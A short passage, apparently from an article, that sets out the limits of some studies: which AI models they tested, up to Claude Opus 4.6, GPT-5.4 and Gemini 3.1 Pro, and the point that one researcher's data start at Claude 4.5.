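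The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the studies covers the newer generations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released. The Claude models Affonso tested start at version 4.5, so we can't tell from his data how forgiving Anthropic's earlier models were under the same conditions.
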